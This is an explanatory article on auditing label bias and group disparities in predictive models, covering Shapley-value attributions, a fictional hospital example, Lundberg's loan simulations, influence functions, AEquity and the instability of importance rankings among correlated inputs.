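In a linear model, the interventional Shapley value of an input is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value for that input and the average value. The clinic's Shapley value is therefore −3 × (Z − 0.5), or −1.5 points for patients who attend and +1.5 for those who don't. Since 80% of group B attends, its average Shapley value for the clinic is −0.9, compared with +0.9 in group A. The difference of −1.8 points is the whole gap between the average predictions, which are 16.6% for group B and 18.4% for group A.

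When breathing rate is added back, it moves the prediction for the fast breather by more than 4 points, far more than the clinic does. But slow, medium and fast breathers are equally common in both groups, so breathing rate's Shapley value averages zero in each group and contributes nothing to the gap. The clinic still accounts for all −1.8 points. An ordinary ranking of inputs by importance would put breathing rate first and might lead an auditor to overlook the clinic, so it helps to divide the gap, rather than the predictions, among the inputs.

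### Lundberg's loan applicants

Lundberg tested the method on simulated loan applications, in which he could introduce one fault at a time. The simulation has 10,000 applicants, about half of them women. Four hidden traits, such as income stability, determine how reliable a borrower is, and the least reliable 40% default. The traits have the same distribution in both sexes. The model's only inputs are four imperfect signs of these traits: job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. It consists of 500 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it (a method called boosting). SHAP's online version of the article includes the code.

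Each tree splits once, on a single input, so the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input. This makes its attributions easier to read than those of a model in which inputs interact. Lundberg measured the gaps below in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), not percentage points, because the model adds its curves together on that scale.

| Scenario | Fault in the data | Predicted risk of women compared with men | Inputs that carry a difference |
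|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No significant difference | None |
| B | Women's incomes under-reported | Higher | Reported income |
| C | Women's late payments under-recorded | Lower | Late payments |
| D | Women's defaults under-recorded | No significant difference | None |
| E | As in D, but the model also receives a purchase score correlated with sex | Lower | Purchase score |
| F | As in E, with women's job histories also under-reported | No measurable difference | Purchase score (lower) and job history (higher) |
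| G | As in F, but the model also receives sex | Lower | Sex (lower) and job history (higher) |

In B and C, errors in an input show up in that input's Shapley values, and in the right direction. In B, women's income is under-reported by about $15,000 on average, which makes them look like worse borrowers. Interpreting the attribution still requires outside knowledge because, as Lundberg points out, it would look the same if women really did earn less.

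Scenario D introduces label bias by recording defaults for 40% of men but only 30% of women. A quarter of women's defaults are therefore missing, the same share that the fictional hospital's device misses in group B. There was no significant gap between men and women in the predictions or in the parts. None of the four inputs is noticeably correlated with sex, so the missing defaults lowered the predictions for both men and women, as in the hospital without a proxy input. A check for equal average predictions would pass this model even though 5% of the labels are wrong.

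The labels in E are as wrong as those in D. The only change is an added input, the applicant's purchase score at an imaginary "brand X". The code computes this score as sex plus random noise, so it has nothing to do with repaying loans. Given the size of the noise, a random woman would score higher than a random man about 81% of the time, which makes the score about as strong a proxy as the clinic. The gap appeared with this input, and the decomposition assigned it to the purchase score.

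However, the score was recorded without error. The decomposition found the input through which the label bias reached the predictions, and an auditor who concluded that the purchase data were faulty would be checking the wrong column. This partly answers the earlier question about the doctor who examines the hospital's model. The doctor would learn that the clinic lowers predictions for group B by 1.8 points relative to group A, but not that the device is the reason.

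Scenario F combines label bias with an input error. Missing defaults make women look safer, and shortened job histories make them look riskier. These effects cancelled overall, so average predictions for women and men were about equal, but the decomposition showed both effects. They don't necessarily cancel for an individual applicant. A woman with a low purchase score is penalized for her shortened job history and gets little of the benefit from the missing defaults.

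### Adding the group as an input

After scenario F, an auditor would see two inputs whose Shapley values differ between the sexes, but would not know which difference came from a faulty input and which from a faulty label. Lundberg proposes retraining the model with sex as an input, only for diagnosis. Sex predicts the label errors better than any proxy can, so the effect of label bias should move to sex, while the effect of an error in an input should stay with that input. In scenario G, the entire difference attributed to the purchase score moved to sex, while the difference attributed to job history didn't change. Lundberg concluded that the purchase score difference had come from label bias and the job history difference from a faulty input.

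The hospital can run the same test. With the group as an input (G = 1 for group B), the best model is 20 − 5G. Within each group, the clinic doesn't help predict the label, so its coefficient falls to zero and the group accounts for the whole gap of −5 points. The table shows that the result is less clear with conditional Shapley values.

| Model and version of the Shapley value | Carried by the clinic | Carried by the group | Total gap |
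|---|---|---|---|
| 19 − 3Z, interventional | −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 19 − 3Z, conditional | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| 20 − 5G, interventional | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 20 − 5G, conditional | −0.9 | −4.1 | −5 |

Conditional Shapley values still assign −0.9 points to the clinic after the model has stopped using it. An auditor who expected the value to fall to zero might conclude that something was wrong with the clinic data.

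The test assumes that the true outcome is equally common in both groups. Lundberg's simulation satisfies this assumption by making true defaults independent of sex. If true rates differ for reasons that the inputs don't capture, the group variable's attribution reflects that real difference as well as the label bias.

Even when the assumption holds, the group variable's Shapley value can reflect something other than label bias. Suppose the hospital's labels were correct, but a sensor read two breaths a minute too low for everyone in group B, and each extra breath a minute raised the true risk by one point. A model with the group as an input would learn to add 2 points for group B to make up for the sensor. Shapley values would then attribute −2 points to breathing rate and +2 to the group, although every label was right. This is the correction for input measurement bias described earlier,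 and it should also happen in scenario G. There, the part of the gap attributed to sex probably combines the label bias with a correction for women's shortened job histories, so it doesn't measure either one separately.

The total is more informative than the group's part. A well-fitted model that receives the group reproduces the whole gap in the labels, and if the true rates are equal, all of that gap is label bias. But anyone willing to assume equal true rates can find the same number without a model or Shapley values by comparing the recorded rates, which are 30% and 40% for the loans and 15% and 20% at the hospital. The decomposition also shows how the error reaches the predictions of the model in use, which does not receive the group.

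### Other ways to divide a disparity

Several later methods change or extend Lundberg's step, which uses averages within groups. *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) builds the gap into the value function by multiplying each person's prediction by a positive weight in one group and a negative weight in the other, chosen so that the Shapley values add up to the gap. With interventional Shapley values, this splits the gap among the inputs in the same way as Lundberg's method if both use the same scale, because multiplying a prediction by a constant multiplies its Shapley values by that constant. The formulation extends to other measures, such as the gap in the share of true cases that a model finds, but those measures take the recorded labels as the truth.

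Their main experiment is the reverse of adding the group. They trained a small neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex among the inputs. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when sex changed. The part of the gap carried by sex fell to zero, but the gap itself only fell from 0.193 to 0.184, and more than 98% of the predictions stayed the same. Marital status and the person's role in the household, which includes the categories "husband" and "wife", had taken over. In the hospital, withdrawing the group reduces the gap by 64%, because the clinic is a much weaker proxy. (The census gap need not come from label bias, since the recorded incomes may well be right.)

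*Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) measures a disparity by how much a decision reveals about a person's group, in bits. This approach can be applied to decisions made partly by people, which an auditor can't rerun with altered inputs. In one example, two course scores are identical, and an admissions rule uses only the first. The decision reveals half a bit about the applicant's group. An interventional measure assigns the whole half bit to the first score, which correctly describes the rule. But if the committee dropped that score and retrained on the other, the disparity would be the same. The paper's second measure uses only the joint distribution of inputs and decisions, and assigns a quarter of a bit to each score.

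Another of their examples has no gap in averages. A school admits the high-scoring applicants from one group and the low-scoring applicants from the other, in equal numbers. Lundberg's decomposition gives zero for both group and score, since the average Shapley value of each is the same in the two groups. The interventional information measure assigns +0.5 bits to group and −0.5 bits to score, which masks the discrimination.

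Mougan and colleagues object to the use of averages for similar reasons. They prove that the distribution of each input's Shapley values can be the same in two groups while the distribution of predictions differs, and vice versa. They propose training a second model, an "inspector", to predict a person's group from all their Shapley values at once. They tested this in Californian census data, on a model that predicts whether someone's commute exceeds 20 minutes. The model's predictions hardly distinguished Asian from Black people (AUC 0.50), but the Shapley values distinguished them better (AUC 0.68). The inputs thus contributed differently in the two groups, but the differences cancelled out when the model added them up. However, an inspector responds to any such difference, including one caused by a symptom that really is more common in one group.

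Two papers from 2026 deal with the cancellation seen in scenario F. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) add a significance test for whether an input contributes equally in two groups. Using census income data, they found with most versions of their measure that age and working hours lowered women's share of favourable predictions relative to men's, while marital status disadvantaged men. They also note that two inputs can widen a gap equally and still need different responses. If an input raises predictions in both groups but more in one, reducing its role lowers predictions for everyone. If it raises predictions in one group and lowers them in the other, reducing its role helps the second group.

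Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, measure how much cancels. Their *cancellation ratio* is

C = 1 − |total gap| / (sum of the absolute gaps of all parts).

The ratio is 0 if all the parts point the same way and 1 if they cancel completely. The researchers trained 960 models to detect malignant skin lesions or glaucoma, and calculated gaps between groups among patients with the same recorded diagnosis. The parts here are numbers that an image network computes internally, rather than named inputs. The best models trained only to equalise their outputs between groups had ratios of 0.63 to 0.83, so much of their apparent fairness came from differences that offset each other. When the researchers also penalised differences in the parts, the ratios fell to between 0.29 and 0.46, and the gap in error rates fell by 9% to 39%, with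 almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers used results on the test data to choose which models to compare, so the improvement may be smaller in new patients.

Cancellation can make predictions correct. In the breathing sensor example, it does so with −2 points for breathing rate and +2 for the group, which give a ratio of 1. Özbulak and colleagues therefore use the ratio as a diagnostic and don't treat a low value as a goal in itself.

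All these methods describe a model or a set of decisions that already exists. A hospital may also want to know how the disparity would change if it stopped collecting an input. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (Little, Navarro and colleagues, 2026) estimates this by retraining the model. The *occlusion score* is the disparity of a model trained without the input minus the disparity of the full model. The *permutation score* makes the same comparison, but with a model retrained after shuffling the input's values among people instead of removing the input. A negative score means that the input adds to the disparity.

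They tested both scores on 1,000 simulated people with ten inputs. Five of the inputs predicted the outcome, and two of those five were also correlated with the group. Both scores were strongly negative for these two inputs. To avoid training a full model for every input in larger datasets, they trained 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the people and a fifth of the inputs. For each input, they compared the models trained without it to the average of all 2,000. In the census income data, being recorded as a husband had the most negative score, and working hours contributed to both the disparity and accuracy. In a German credit dataset, the length and size of the loan improved accuracy without adding to the disparity between men and women.

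Little and colleagues warn that the permutation score can miss an input's contribution if other inputs carry the same information about the group. Exact occlusion has the same weakness. At the hospital, removing the clinic closes the gap of 1.8 points, so its score is −1.8. But suppose the model also had the second input like the clinic, which raises the gap to 2.65 points. Removing either input would still leave a gap of 1.8 because the other remains, so each would score only −0.85. The two scores add up to −1.7, while Lundberg's method would give each input half of the 2.65-point gap, about −1.32. The occlusion scores correctly show that dropping just one input would achieve little, but an auditor who reads them as each input's share of the bias would underestimate both.

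## Why attribution alone cannot tell a biased label from a real difference

The clinic accounts for a 1.8-point gap between the fictional hospital's average predictions for group A and group B. The gap arises because a device misses a quarter of group B's cases. If the device worked perfectly and group B really were healthier, with low oxygen in 15% of its patients compared with 20% in group A, the clinic would account for exactly the same 1.8 points.

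### Two worlds with the same records

| | Faulty-device world | Real-difference world |
|---|---|---|
| True rate in group A | 20% | 20% |
| True rate in group B | 20% | 15% |
| Share of group B's cases the device misses | 25% | 0% |
| Labelled rate in groups A and B | 20% and 15% | 20% and 15% |
| Prediction for patients who attend the clinic | 16% | 16% |
| Prediction for everyone else | 19% | 19% |
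| Gap between groups carried by the clinic | −1.8 points | −1.8 points |

The argument against using attribution to choose between these worlds has three premises:

1. A feature attribution depends only on the model and the recorded data.
2. The model depends only on the recorded data and on the developers' choices, such as the training method.
3. Both worlds produce the same recorded data with the same probabilities.

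Both worlds therefore also produce the same attributions with the same probabilities. Suppose an auditor reports label bias whenever the attribution assigns more than one point of the gap to the clinic. The auditor will report bias just as often in the real-difference world, where the report is false, as in the faulty-device world, where it is correct, so this rule tells the two worlds apart no better than a coin toss.

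The conclusion also applies to attribution methods other than Shapley values. Retraining the model without an input, or training a second model to predict the group from the attributions, uses the same table of patients, so a more sophisticated attribution method would not help tell a biased label from a real difference.

For any dataset with biased labels, we can imagine a world that would produce the same data with every label correct. There are also many possibilities in between. Group B's recorded rate is 15%, so if the device misses a share m of the group's cases, the true rate is 15% / (1 − m). That is about 16.7% if it misses a tenth and 25% if it misses two fifths. The records fit all of these true rates equally well, and the hospital can rule some of them out only with information from outside the records.

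The choice matters because adding the group as an input can make the model's predictions better in one world and worse in the other. Without that input, the predictions for group B average 16.6%. In the real-difference world, this is 1.6 points too high, and adding the group corrects it. In the faulty-device world, it is 3.4 points too low, and adding the group increases the error to 5 points.

Jones and Glocker (2025) point out in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that opposing causal models can fit the same training data equally well. They conclude that every method for measuring or reducing bias must assume something about causes. One of their medical examples is a disease that is more common in one racial group because of unequal access to health care. In another, a language model extracts labels from radiology reports less accurately in some languages. *No Fair Lunch*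 (2023), which presents such examples in pairs, notes that observational data alone cannot distinguish the causal structures within a pair. It suggests that resampling patients may be a sound response to unequal disease rates, but resampling would not correct wrong labels.

### Adding the group, or assuming a curve

Adding the group as an input does not help, because the best model is then 20 − 5G in both worlds. In SHAP's online version of his article, Lundberg concedes a parallel point about women's recorded incomes, which may reflect reporting errors or lower earnings. He writes that "it is impossible to determine which of these two situations is happening" from the SHAP explanation alone. Nor can a SHAP explanation alone show whether a difference in recorded rates of low oxygen reflects a difference in true rates.

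An assumption about the shape of the true risk can sometimes make it possible to tell a biased label from a real difference. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, first show that noisy labels alone do not determine the true error rates, even if the errors depend only on the true outcome. Their proof mixes a few healthy patients into the true description of the sick ones and adjusts the error rates to compensate, which leaves the records exactly the same.

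They then assume that the log-odds of the true outcome are a linear function of known features of the inputs, none of which is redundant. Under this assumption, the noisy labels do determine the error rates. For example, if patients' true risk rises towards 100% along such a curve and the device misses a quarter of cases, the labelled rate levels off at 75%. The gap between that plateau and 100% is the miss rate.

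The fictional hospital has no patients near the plateau. When all true risks lie between 15% and 25%, a curve lowered by a quarter looks almost the same as an ordinary curve that starts lower. The clinic alone provides only two points, and a curve of this type can pass through any two. If the true risk follows some other curve, the method can also give a wrong answer that looks certain.

### What doctors would have to know

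Knowing that an input has no causal effect does not rule out either world. Attending a particular clinic does not change anyone's blood oxygen in either one, but in the real-difference world it still helps to predict low oxygen because most of the clinic's patients belong to the healthier group. The model's use of the clinic therefore need not come from an error.

The doctor could tell a biased label from a real difference if they knew that patients with the same inputs had the same true risk in both groups, because the gap in the labels would then have to be error. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence (2021)* uses assumptions about underdiagnosis to estimate how much more common partner violence is in one group than in another, from records that miss many cases. One assumption is that all true cases within a group are equally likely to receive a diagnosis, although that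 likelihood may differ between groups. The method estimates only the ratio of the two true rates, which is easier than estimating each rate.

For the hospital, suppose that there are no false positives and that patients with the same inputs have the same true risk in both groups. Positive labels are 0.75 times as common in group B as among comparable patients in group A, so the device must detect group B's cases 0.75 times as often. Dividing the ratio of labelled rates, also 0.75, by this detection ratio gives a true-rate ratio of 1. The calculation doesn't use attribution, and it would also give 1 in the real-difference world, where the equal-risk assumption is false.

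Doctors will rarely be sure of such an assumption. For example, if group B is younger and age is not an input, a real difference in risk is quite plausible. *Fairness On The Ground (2021)*, which covers fairness in working commercial systems, warns that proposed corrections for biased labels rely on assumptions about each group's true outcomes that may not always hold.

### A reason to check the labels

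Even if an attribution can't establish label bias, it might give someone a reason to look for it. This is the most convincing defence of the method, especially when the hospital has not recorded group membership. Nobody can then compare the two groups' labelled rates, but an attribution still shows that attending the clinic lowers a patient's predicted risk. A doctor who sees no medical reason for this may ask where the labels came from. If the hospital does record group membership, someone can compare the labelled rates of 20% and 15% and ask the same question without a model.

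The absence of a suspicious attribution is no reassurance, however, as Lundberg's simulation with biased labels and no proxy input showed.

People also probably would not notice the warning. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation (2022)* observes that explanation methods have often revealed misleading signals that researchers already suspected, but seem less effective at revealing unexpected ones. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations (2020)* trained a model on photographs of birds and dogs with 10% of the labels reversed. For the mislabelled photographs, its attributions looked much like those from a model trained with the correct labels. Participants in a user study tended to reject the faulty model, but they relied on its predicted labels rather than the attributions. The label errors were random, so the experiment does not test label bias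 directly. The participants could also see whether a photograph showed a bird, while nobody can see from a clinic record whether a patient's oxygen was low.

In *Medicine After Death*, Akintande, Bigdeli and Feragen (2025) used COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants with two sets of labels, one known to be highly biased and the other a widely accepted stand-in for the true outcome. Explanations highlighted different inputs depending on which labels the researchers used for training. The researchers needed both sets to see this difference, so the study doesn't show that attribution alone can detect biased labels. An auditor with only the biased labels gets one list of important inputs and nothing to compare it with. Akintande and colleagues warn that such an auditor may misinterpret what causes the different outcomes.

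### Fifty blood tests

A small number of trusted labels can distinguish a biased label from a real difference, which the attributions alone cannot do. The random blood tests suggested earlier would find missed cases in group B only in the faulty-device world. In that world, testing 50 group B patients with negative labels would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. Measuring how many cases the device misses would take more tests.

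In the diabetes example from *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, a label that also counted positive blood tests exposed the model's error in the same way. Trusted labels can also prevent some of the harm. In the experiment by Stanley and colleagues, biased labels for one random group of mammograms harmed all three groups, but choosing the cut-off on correct labels kept the results close to normal.

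### Tracing errors to training patients

Feature attribution divides a prediction among inputs, but a label error belongs to a particular patient's record. *Data attribution* methods instead estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. The most direct way is to remove one patient, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes, but repeating this for every patient would take far too long. An *influence function* estimates the change without retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives the derivation.

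Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on patient z, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. Training finds the θ with the smallest average loss. At this minimum, the slopes of the individual losses sum to zero.

Now give one training patient, z, a little extra weight, ε. The slopes no longer cancel, so the minimum moves. It moves less if the average loss curves steeply around the minimum. If H is the matrix of these curvatures, called the Hessian, and ∇ means "slope", then

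dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Multiplying this shift by the slope of the loss for a test patient gives the effect on that patient:

influence = −∇L(test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

A positive influence means that giving z more weight makes the prediction for the test patient worse, so researchers call z harmful. They call z helpful if the influence is negative. Removing z from the n training patients corresponds to setting ε to −1/n.

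The hospital's 1,000 clinic patients provide a simple example. Suppose the model for them is a single number, θ = 0.16, fitted by least squares. If y is a training patient's label and t is the test patient's label, the formula becomes

influence = −2 × (t − 0.16) × (y − 0.16).

Let the test patient be someone whose low oxygen the device missed.

| Training patient's label | Influence if a blood test supplies the test label (t = 1) | Influence if the device supplies it (t = 0) |
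|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen (y = 1) | −1.41, helpful | +0.27, harmful |
| Not low (y = 0) | +0.27, harmful | −0.05, helpful |

With the blood test as the standard, the negative training labels, which include all the missed cases, are harmful. With the device as the standard, the signs reverse, so the missed cases appear helpful and the correct positive labels appear harmful. The test labels determine what the method counts as an error. If they come from the device, the method again gives identical results in the two worlds.

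Even the blood test does not identify which labels are wrong. Of the 840 clinic patients with negative labels, 800 are healthy and 40 are missed cases. All 840 have the same influence because they have the same input and label. To separate them, the model would need inputs that reveal the true outcome, such as an image in which the disease is visible.

A related score, *self-influence*, needs no test set because it measures how each training patient affects the model's loss on that same patient. It tends to find labels that differ from those of similar patients. This can work for isolated errors, but if a device makes the same error throughout a recognisable group, the wrong labels match one another and the score may miss them.

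### From handwritten digits to chest X-rays

In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tested whether influence functions can find deliberately introduced label errors. They took about 11,800 images of handwritten fours and nines and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. After training a small neural network, they averaged each training image's influence over all the test images that the network misclassified. One cut-off on this average caught almost 90% of the wrong labels (roughly 1,070 of 1,190) and wrongly flagged only 0.40% of the correct ones (about 40).

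They then used chest X-rays labelled for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and changed 20% of the positive training labels to negative. Wrong labels again tended to have higher influence, but many correct labels also scored highly. Three of the ten most harmful training images for one misclassified X-ray had wrong labels. Jørgensen and colleagues consider this notable because only 20% of the training labels were wrong, but at that rate, three or more wrong labels in ten would occur by chance about a third of the time. The true rate was lower because they changed only positive labels, which makes the result somewhat stronger, but it still comes from a single X-ray.

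Some of the weakness may come from the calculation. A network with 11 million parameters has a Hessian too large to compute, so the researchers used only the last layer. Zhu and Cangelosi also point out that the derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum and a model that has reached it, which is rarely true of deep networks. Other researchers have found that influence estimates for such networks can differ from the results of retraining. The X-rays probably contributed too, because a missed effusion is often less obvious than a nine labelled as a four.

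The experiments differ from an audit of label bias in two ways. The wrong labels were concentrated in one class (the nines, or the patients with an effusion) rather than in one group of patients. To find label bias, an auditor would also have to compare the errors in each group. More importantly, the researchers changed only the training labels. A "misclassified" test image is one whose prediction disagrees with its test label, so the procedure depends on the test labels being right. In a hospital, the same device or the same doctors would usually have produced both sets of labels.

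### How many correct labels does this take?

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, found that about 50 suitable examples can be enough. They studied reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. They took 15,000 human choices and reversed 6.56% of them to favour longer answers. In a separate experiment, they reversed 4.17% to favour flattering ones. Then they measured each choice's influence on a validation set selected to be free of the bias being tested.

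The AUC for finding the reversed choices was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 or less for other scoring methods. The method is accurate enough to help decide which choices to recheck, but not to correct them automatically. When it caught 80% of the choices reversed for length, it also flagged about a third of the others, so only about one in seven flagged choices had been reversed.

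Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original, unreversed choices. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 choices it ranked most harmful to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. This is better evidence than the results on planted errors, because these mistakes were already in the data.

The validation set had to match the suspected bias. To find a preference for length, the researchers used examples in which the better answer was short. Using examples from another dataset instead reduced the AUC to 0.62. When they reversed the choices with the highest influence and retrained, accuracy rose by up to 14 points on examples where the short answer was better, exceeding that of a model trained on the original data, but fell by up to 7 points where the long answer was better. The method moves a model towards whatever standard the validation set contains, and people have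 to supply that standard.

The hospital could do the same with its blood tests if it had inputs that reveal low oxygen. The tests themselves would show whether the device misses cases in group B. Influence functions could then help staff decide which old records to check first.

### Auditing labels without a correct set

Two recent methods are meant to find label bias without correct labels. One comes from *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) and applies to segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an object, such as a tumour. The researchers split the images into five parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. They then counted the pixels where a confident prediction contradicted the recorded outline, relative to the size of the object.

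They first tested this on photographs of faces, shrinking the outlines for a chosen share of the women. The disagreement rate for women rose from 3.1% with no altered outlines to 9.3% when a quarter were too small and 15.0% when half were, while the rate for men stayed near 3%. The audit also detected that the outlines were too small rather than too large.

Shrinking all the women's outlines weakened the signal, as the two-worlds argument predicts. When only some of the outlines are too small, a model can learn the correct edge from the others, and its predictions will then differ from the small ones. When all of them are too small, the model learns to predict small outlines for women, so its predictions differ less from the labels.

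On photographs of skin lesions, the disagreement rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers altered anything. The labels for darker skin may be worse, or the lesions may be harder to outline. Parikh and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate these explanations without verified labels. They recommend using an expert or a verified subset of images to confirm which group has the better labels before correcting the model.

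Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) take a different approach with AEquity, which they present in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* as a way to find problems in both the labels and the rest of the data. AEquity uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. For each combination of group and label, such as Black patients labelled high-risk, they train the autoencoder on samples of increasing size and record how the reconstruction error falls. From the curvature of this line they estimate a sample size and report its base-2 logarithm as the AEq value. A higher value suggests that the patients are harder to learn from, for example because they are more varied.

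Gulamali and colleagues infer that a label may mean different things in two groups if the groups' AEq values differ. Given several candidate labels, they choose the one whose AEq values differ least between the groups. They also compare each group's value with the value for both groups together to decide whether to collect more data from everyone or mainly from one group.

AEquity was tested on three datasets. The test on the health-care cost data used 1,024 patients and three candidate labels. Among patients at high risk according to total cost, the AEq values of Black and White patients differed by 0.47, which corresponds to a sample size about 1.4 times as large for one group as for the other. With the number of active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not statistically significant. AEquity therefore led to the same choice of label as the original study, using about 3%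 of the data and no correct labels. However, the choice of inputs may partly explain this result. The inputs describe patients' illnesses, so patients selected for having many chronic conditions could be expected to have similar inputs.

Using AEquity to choose which patients to add to a chest X-ray dataset reduced differences in AUC between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. But this experiment changed the mix of patients. Gulamali and colleagues did not examine label bias in the X-rays because they had no gold-standard labels beyond those already in the dataset.

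The researchers used the third dataset, an American health survey, to predict death from any cause. The AEq values of Black and White participants differed by 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five years, so the researchers chose the five-year label. Deaths are among the more reliable facts in medical data, so recording errors probably don't explain much of this difference. People who die within a year may be more varied in one group than in the other. Changing the label also changed what the model predicts, and a hospital that needs one-year predictions can't use a five-year label just because the groups look more alike.

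Instead of correct labels, AEquity relies on outside information. Someone must propose candidate labels, at least one of which is good, and the user must assume that patients with the same label should look alike across groups. That assumption can be wrong when a disease presents differently between groups, as heart attacks may in women and men.

AEquity can also make the opposite error. In the fictional hospital, the device misses a random quarter of group B's cases, so the cases it detects have the same mix of slow, medium and fast breathers as those in group A. The clinic input differs between the groups, but an input that is "yes" for 80% of patients is as easy to compress as one that is "yes" for 20%. AEquity would therefore find no difference between the groups' positive labels, although a quarter of group B's are missing. When it does find a distorted label, Gulamali and colleagues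 acknowledge that fixing it may require new gold-standard labels, which take time, money and medical expertise to obtain.

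## How far attributions can be trusted in practice

If the hospital already suspects its labels, it may only want to know which input carries the bias into the predictions. The two-worlds argument does not rule out using attribution to find that input, because the answer depends on the model and not on patients' true oxygen levels. But the attribution can change when the developers retrain the model or rerun the explanation software, and even a correct attribution may not help the person who reads it.

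### Two columns for the same clinic

Hospital databases often record the same fact twice. Suppose the fictional hospital's registration desk and billing office both record whether a patient attends the clinic. The two columns differ for only 10 of the 2,000 patients. Within each group, as many patients are "yes" only in the registration column as are "yes" only in the billing column, so each column is still "yes" for 80% of group B and 20% of group A.

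The two columns predict the labels about equally well, so a model's training loss is almost the same whichever one it uses. All four models below start from 19% and make the same predictions for the 1,990 patients whose columns agree.

| Effect of "yes" in the registration column | Effect of "yes" in the billing column | Gap carried by registration | Gap carried by billing | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
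| −3 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| −5 | +2 | −3.0 | +1.2 | −1.8 |

Each attribution correctly describes its own model, but an auditor of the first model would blame the registration column and clear the billing column, while an auditor of the second would do the reverse. In the fourth model, the billing column even seems to help group B.

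*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking method avoids this problem. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the model gives the first more importance, *stable* if it stays the same when developers retrain the model, and *complete* if it decides the order of every pair. When equally good models can rank correlated inputs in opposite orders, no ranking has all three properties.

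The proof needs only two models, one that relies more on registration and another that relies more on billing. A complete ranking must put one of these columns above the other, say registration above billing. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for both models, so it is not faithful to the second. The practical importance of this result depends on how often real models disagree in this way.

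How a model divides credit between two correlated inputs depends partly on the training method. In boosting, the first tree captures much of the signal that the two inputs share, so later trees gain less from using the other input. Caraker and colleagues' theory predicts that, at a correlation of 0.9, the model will use the first input about five times as often as the second. In their simulations with one-split trees, the ratio was only about two. The lasso, a linear method that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, tends to keep one of the two inputs and drop the other. Random forests build their trees independently and spread the credit more evenly.

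To measure how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, and examined pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if more than a tenth of the models disagreed with the majority about which input ranked higher in at least one such pair. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 93% of those with 20 or more inputs. Because one pair is enough, the figure does not mean that the *most important* input changes in 68% of datasets, although the paper's introduction reads that way. Six of the nine "healthcare-related" datasets were unstable, but one of the nine is about software defects.

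Correlation between inputs does not by itself make their importance ranking unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and were about equally important, and their order flipped between models 48% of the time. Another pair in the same dataset had a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2% of the time, because one input clearly mattered more. A set of loan records had three correlated pairs and no instability.

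### When an audit becomes a coin toss

Caraker and colleagues apply their result to audits for proxy discrimination. Suppose an auditor flags a proxy input if it ranks above a harmless input correlated with it. If the two inputs are strongly correlated and equally important on average, the proxy will rank higher in about half of trained models. Two auditors who each train a model on the same data will then reach opposite conclusions about half the time.

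If chance determined which of the two clinic columns received the attribution, it would do little harm, since both are proxies and either would lead the auditor to the clinic. It would be worse if the second input were a diagnosis that the clinic specialises in, because the auditor might then see only an ordinary medical fact and miss the suspicious location.

The coin toss is the extreme case, however. If d is the average difference in importance between two inputs and s is the standard deviation of that difference across retrained models, the researchers estimate the chance that one model reverses the usual order as

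flip rate = Φ(−d / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rate is 50% when d is zero, but it is already down to 16% when d equals s. The formal condition in their audit theorem admits differences of that size, for which "coin toss" is too strong. Among 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, those with d below half of s flipped 18% of the time on average, while the formula predicted 40%. A single-model audit of closely matched inputs is unreliable, but usually not as unreliable as a coin.

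Explanations given to individuals can also vary between models. The researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income inputs and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for the rejection depended on which model was used.

### Averaging, or adding up

One remedy is to train about 25 models with different random seeds and average their attributions. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, this reduced the flip rate among correlated inputs from 16–19% to 3–4%. Interchangeable inputs receive nearly equal average attributions, so the method does not provide a complete ranking. Training five models first can show which pairs of inputs need this averaging.

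Averaging 25 models is not always enough. Perimeter and area in the breast cancer data still flipped 30% of the time with 25. The researchers report no flips with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 was probably the same average. This pair needs about 120 models by their own formula.

The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but the hospital wants to know about the one model that scores its patients. Averaging also doesn't help distinguish a biased label from a real difference, because all 25 models learn from the same labels.

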